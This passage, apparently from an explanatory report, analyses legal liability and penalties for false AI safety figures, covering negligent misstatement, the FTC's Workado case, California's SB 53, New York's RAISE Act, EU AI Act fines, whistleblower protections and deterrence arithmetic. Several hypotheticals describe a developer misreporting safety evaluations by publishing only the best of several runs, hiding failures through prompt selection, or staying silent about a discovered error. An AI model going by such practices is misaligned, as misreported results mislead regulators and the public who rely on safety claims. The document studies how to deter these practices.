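The upstream developer that produced the 1% figure, the homework company that repeated it to the school district, and any auditor that vouched for it may each be answerable for it. The legal details vary by country and, in the United States, by state, but three kinds of claim are the most likely.

| Claim | What the claimant broadly has to show | Is an honest mistake a defence? |
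|---|---|---|
| Negligent misstatement | A business carelessly gave false information to people it expected to rely on it, and the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money | Only if the business took reasonable care |
| Deceptive marketing | The statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice | Usually not, when a US regulator brings the case |
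| Securities fraud | The company made a materially false or misleading statement knowingly or recklessly, investors relied on it, and it caused their loss | Yes, unless the company was reckless |

The homework company would struggle to win a claim for negligent misstatement. It would have to show that the developer was careless, but a developer can make many of the mistakes that affect safety results while following normal practice. It would also have to show that relying on the 1% figure caused its loss. The developer could reply that the figure described the March version with a filter on, while the company had fine-tuned the model, added a search tool and moved to a host with no filter. Their contract may also limit the developer's liability.

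The school district may have a better case against the homework company, which told it that the model had passed safety tests. That was literally true, but it could still mislead a customer into thinking that someone had tested the finished product.

An auditor's liability depends a good deal on who it knew would read its report. US courts have often been reluctant to make auditors liable to everyone who sees their work. If the allegations against Delve are true, its clients' customers relied on empty reports. Each customer might still have to show that the auditor expected it to rely on the report.

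Investors have the hardest case to prove because they need evidence of what the company's managers knew. A false figure for the rate of harmful responses would also have to matter to the share price, which is more plausible for a company that sells little besides its model than for one like Microsoft.

### The Workado case

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against Workado and a settlement with the company over its accuracy claims for an AI product. Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing had put the accuracy at 53% on general-purpose text.

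In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleged that the 98% accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked the evidence for it when it made the claim. The allegation about evidence matters most for safety results, because the FTC could win on it without proving the true accuracy. The FTC also alleged that the developers had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. Those customers might have learned very little from even an accurate score on academic papers.

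One of them could have discovered this in an afternoon by testing the tool on ten marketing texts of known origin. A tool that is right 98% of the time has less than a 0.1% chance of making three or more mistakes on ten texts, while a tool that is right 53% of the time has about a 92% chance.

Under the final order, Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. It must also send compliance reports to the FTC and email eligible customers about the settlement. That email, required by a regulator, is the closest thing to a recall notice in any of these cases.

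The terms the FTC lists don't include a payment, and Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies over the company's hallucination rates involved no penalty either. A company that breaks a final FTC order of this kind can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, so most of the financial risk comes with the second offence.

### Fines for false statements about AI risk

The newer AI laws have larger penalties but cover a narrower set of statements. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that makes such a statement can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

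A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that weakened earlier drafts of the bill. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption probably covers most honest errors that affect safety results, such as a judge model that misreads stories.

New York's RAISE Act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the governor's announcement when she signed it. The penalties apply to false statements as well as missing reports.

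Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. An honest but careless answer can therefore lead to a fine. If the AI Office wants this power to cover a number in a system card, it would do well to request the number formally from the developer.

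The 1% figure could fall outside California's rule, because bad dieting advice from Model M to students would be harmful but far from catastrophic. The model's hacking score is much more likely to fall under it.

### Employees who know about the error

A false statement can lead to a fine only if somebody finds out that it is false. If Model M's developer ran its test five times and published only the best result, an employee who has seen the other four results could report them, even if nobody outside the company has re-run the test.

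SB 53 protects some of these employees from retaliation. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that they can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. An employee who knew that a published biology result was false could use the second ground without having to show that the model was dangerous.

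Companies must also offer an anonymous way to report problems, give monthly updates on their response to a report, and brief officers and directors quarterly, according to a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk. If an employee sues over retaliation, the court can require the employer to prove it acted for other reasons, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

The legislature removed contractors from these protections. This leaves a gap in safety testing, because a developer may hire outside staff to write prompts or label the model's answers, and they may be the first to notice that 30 awkward prompts are missing. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to reports of AI Act violations, covers people who work for contractors.

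Legal protection doesn't remove all the risk. An employee may win a retaliation case two years after losing the job. Employees who run a flawed test in good faith may also not know about the error, so they have nothing to report.

### Whether the penalties deter

A developer that cares only about money will avoid a false statement if

chance of a check × chance that the check detects it × penalty > gain.

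Suppose a false hacking score would let Model M's developer release the model early and gain $5 million. If the penalty were $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation, the developer would come out $4 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught, so no amount of checking would deter it.

With a penalty of $15 million, the chance that the regulator checks a result multiplied by the chance that a re-run detects a false one has to exceed one in three. If a re-run detects 80% of false results, the regulator has to check about 42% of results. If the developer has hidden the problem in its choice of prompts and a re-run detects only 30%, checking every result wouldn't be enough, because the expected penalty would be at most $4.5 million, below the required $5 million.

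The EU's maximum fine looks like a much stronger deterrent for a large company. If turnover is $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, and a chance of being caught of about 1 in 120 would be enough for the expected fine to match a gain of $5 million. But a company of that size may also gain more. If the false result brought in an extra 1% of its annual turnover, or $200 million, the regulator would again have to catch one in three. Actual fines are also often well below the maximum.

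The inequality assumes that the developer keeps its gain after being caught. If it has to give the money back, the chance of being caught only has to exceed

gain / (gain + penalty).

The required chance of detection is then 25% with the $15 million penalty and 83% with the $1 million penalty. Even California's penalty could therefore deter if the gain is also taken back, but only with more checking than any regulator is likely to do.

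Lost reputation adds to the penalty. If exposure would cost the developer $10 million in sales on top of a $1 million fine, the expected loss would exceed the $5 million gain once the chance of being caught rose above about 45%. Repeated violations also add to the fine. A developer that made ten separate false statements could be fined up to $10 million under SB 53, though it is unclear whether a court would count one false figure repeated in ten documents as ten violations.

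Criminal law can send individuals to prison. A manager might accept a $1 million fine on the company's behalf but not the risk of being prosecuted personally, as three former officials of Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories were.

Whistleblowers raise the chance of detection without a re-run. If five employees know that a result is false, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. That would be enough with the $15 million penalty. In practice, the employees would influence one another, and a developer that feared a leak could let fewer people see the logs.

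Large penalties can also discourage a developer from correcting an honest mistake. Suppose a developer discovers after release that the 1% should have been 4%, and there is a 20% chance that someone else will find out. If the penalty is $15 million either way, staying silent has an expected cost of $3 million, while reporting the error costs the full $15 million. A regulator that wants developers to report such errors would have to charge less than $3 million for those reported promptly, and keep the full penalty for developers that knew about an error and didn't correct it.
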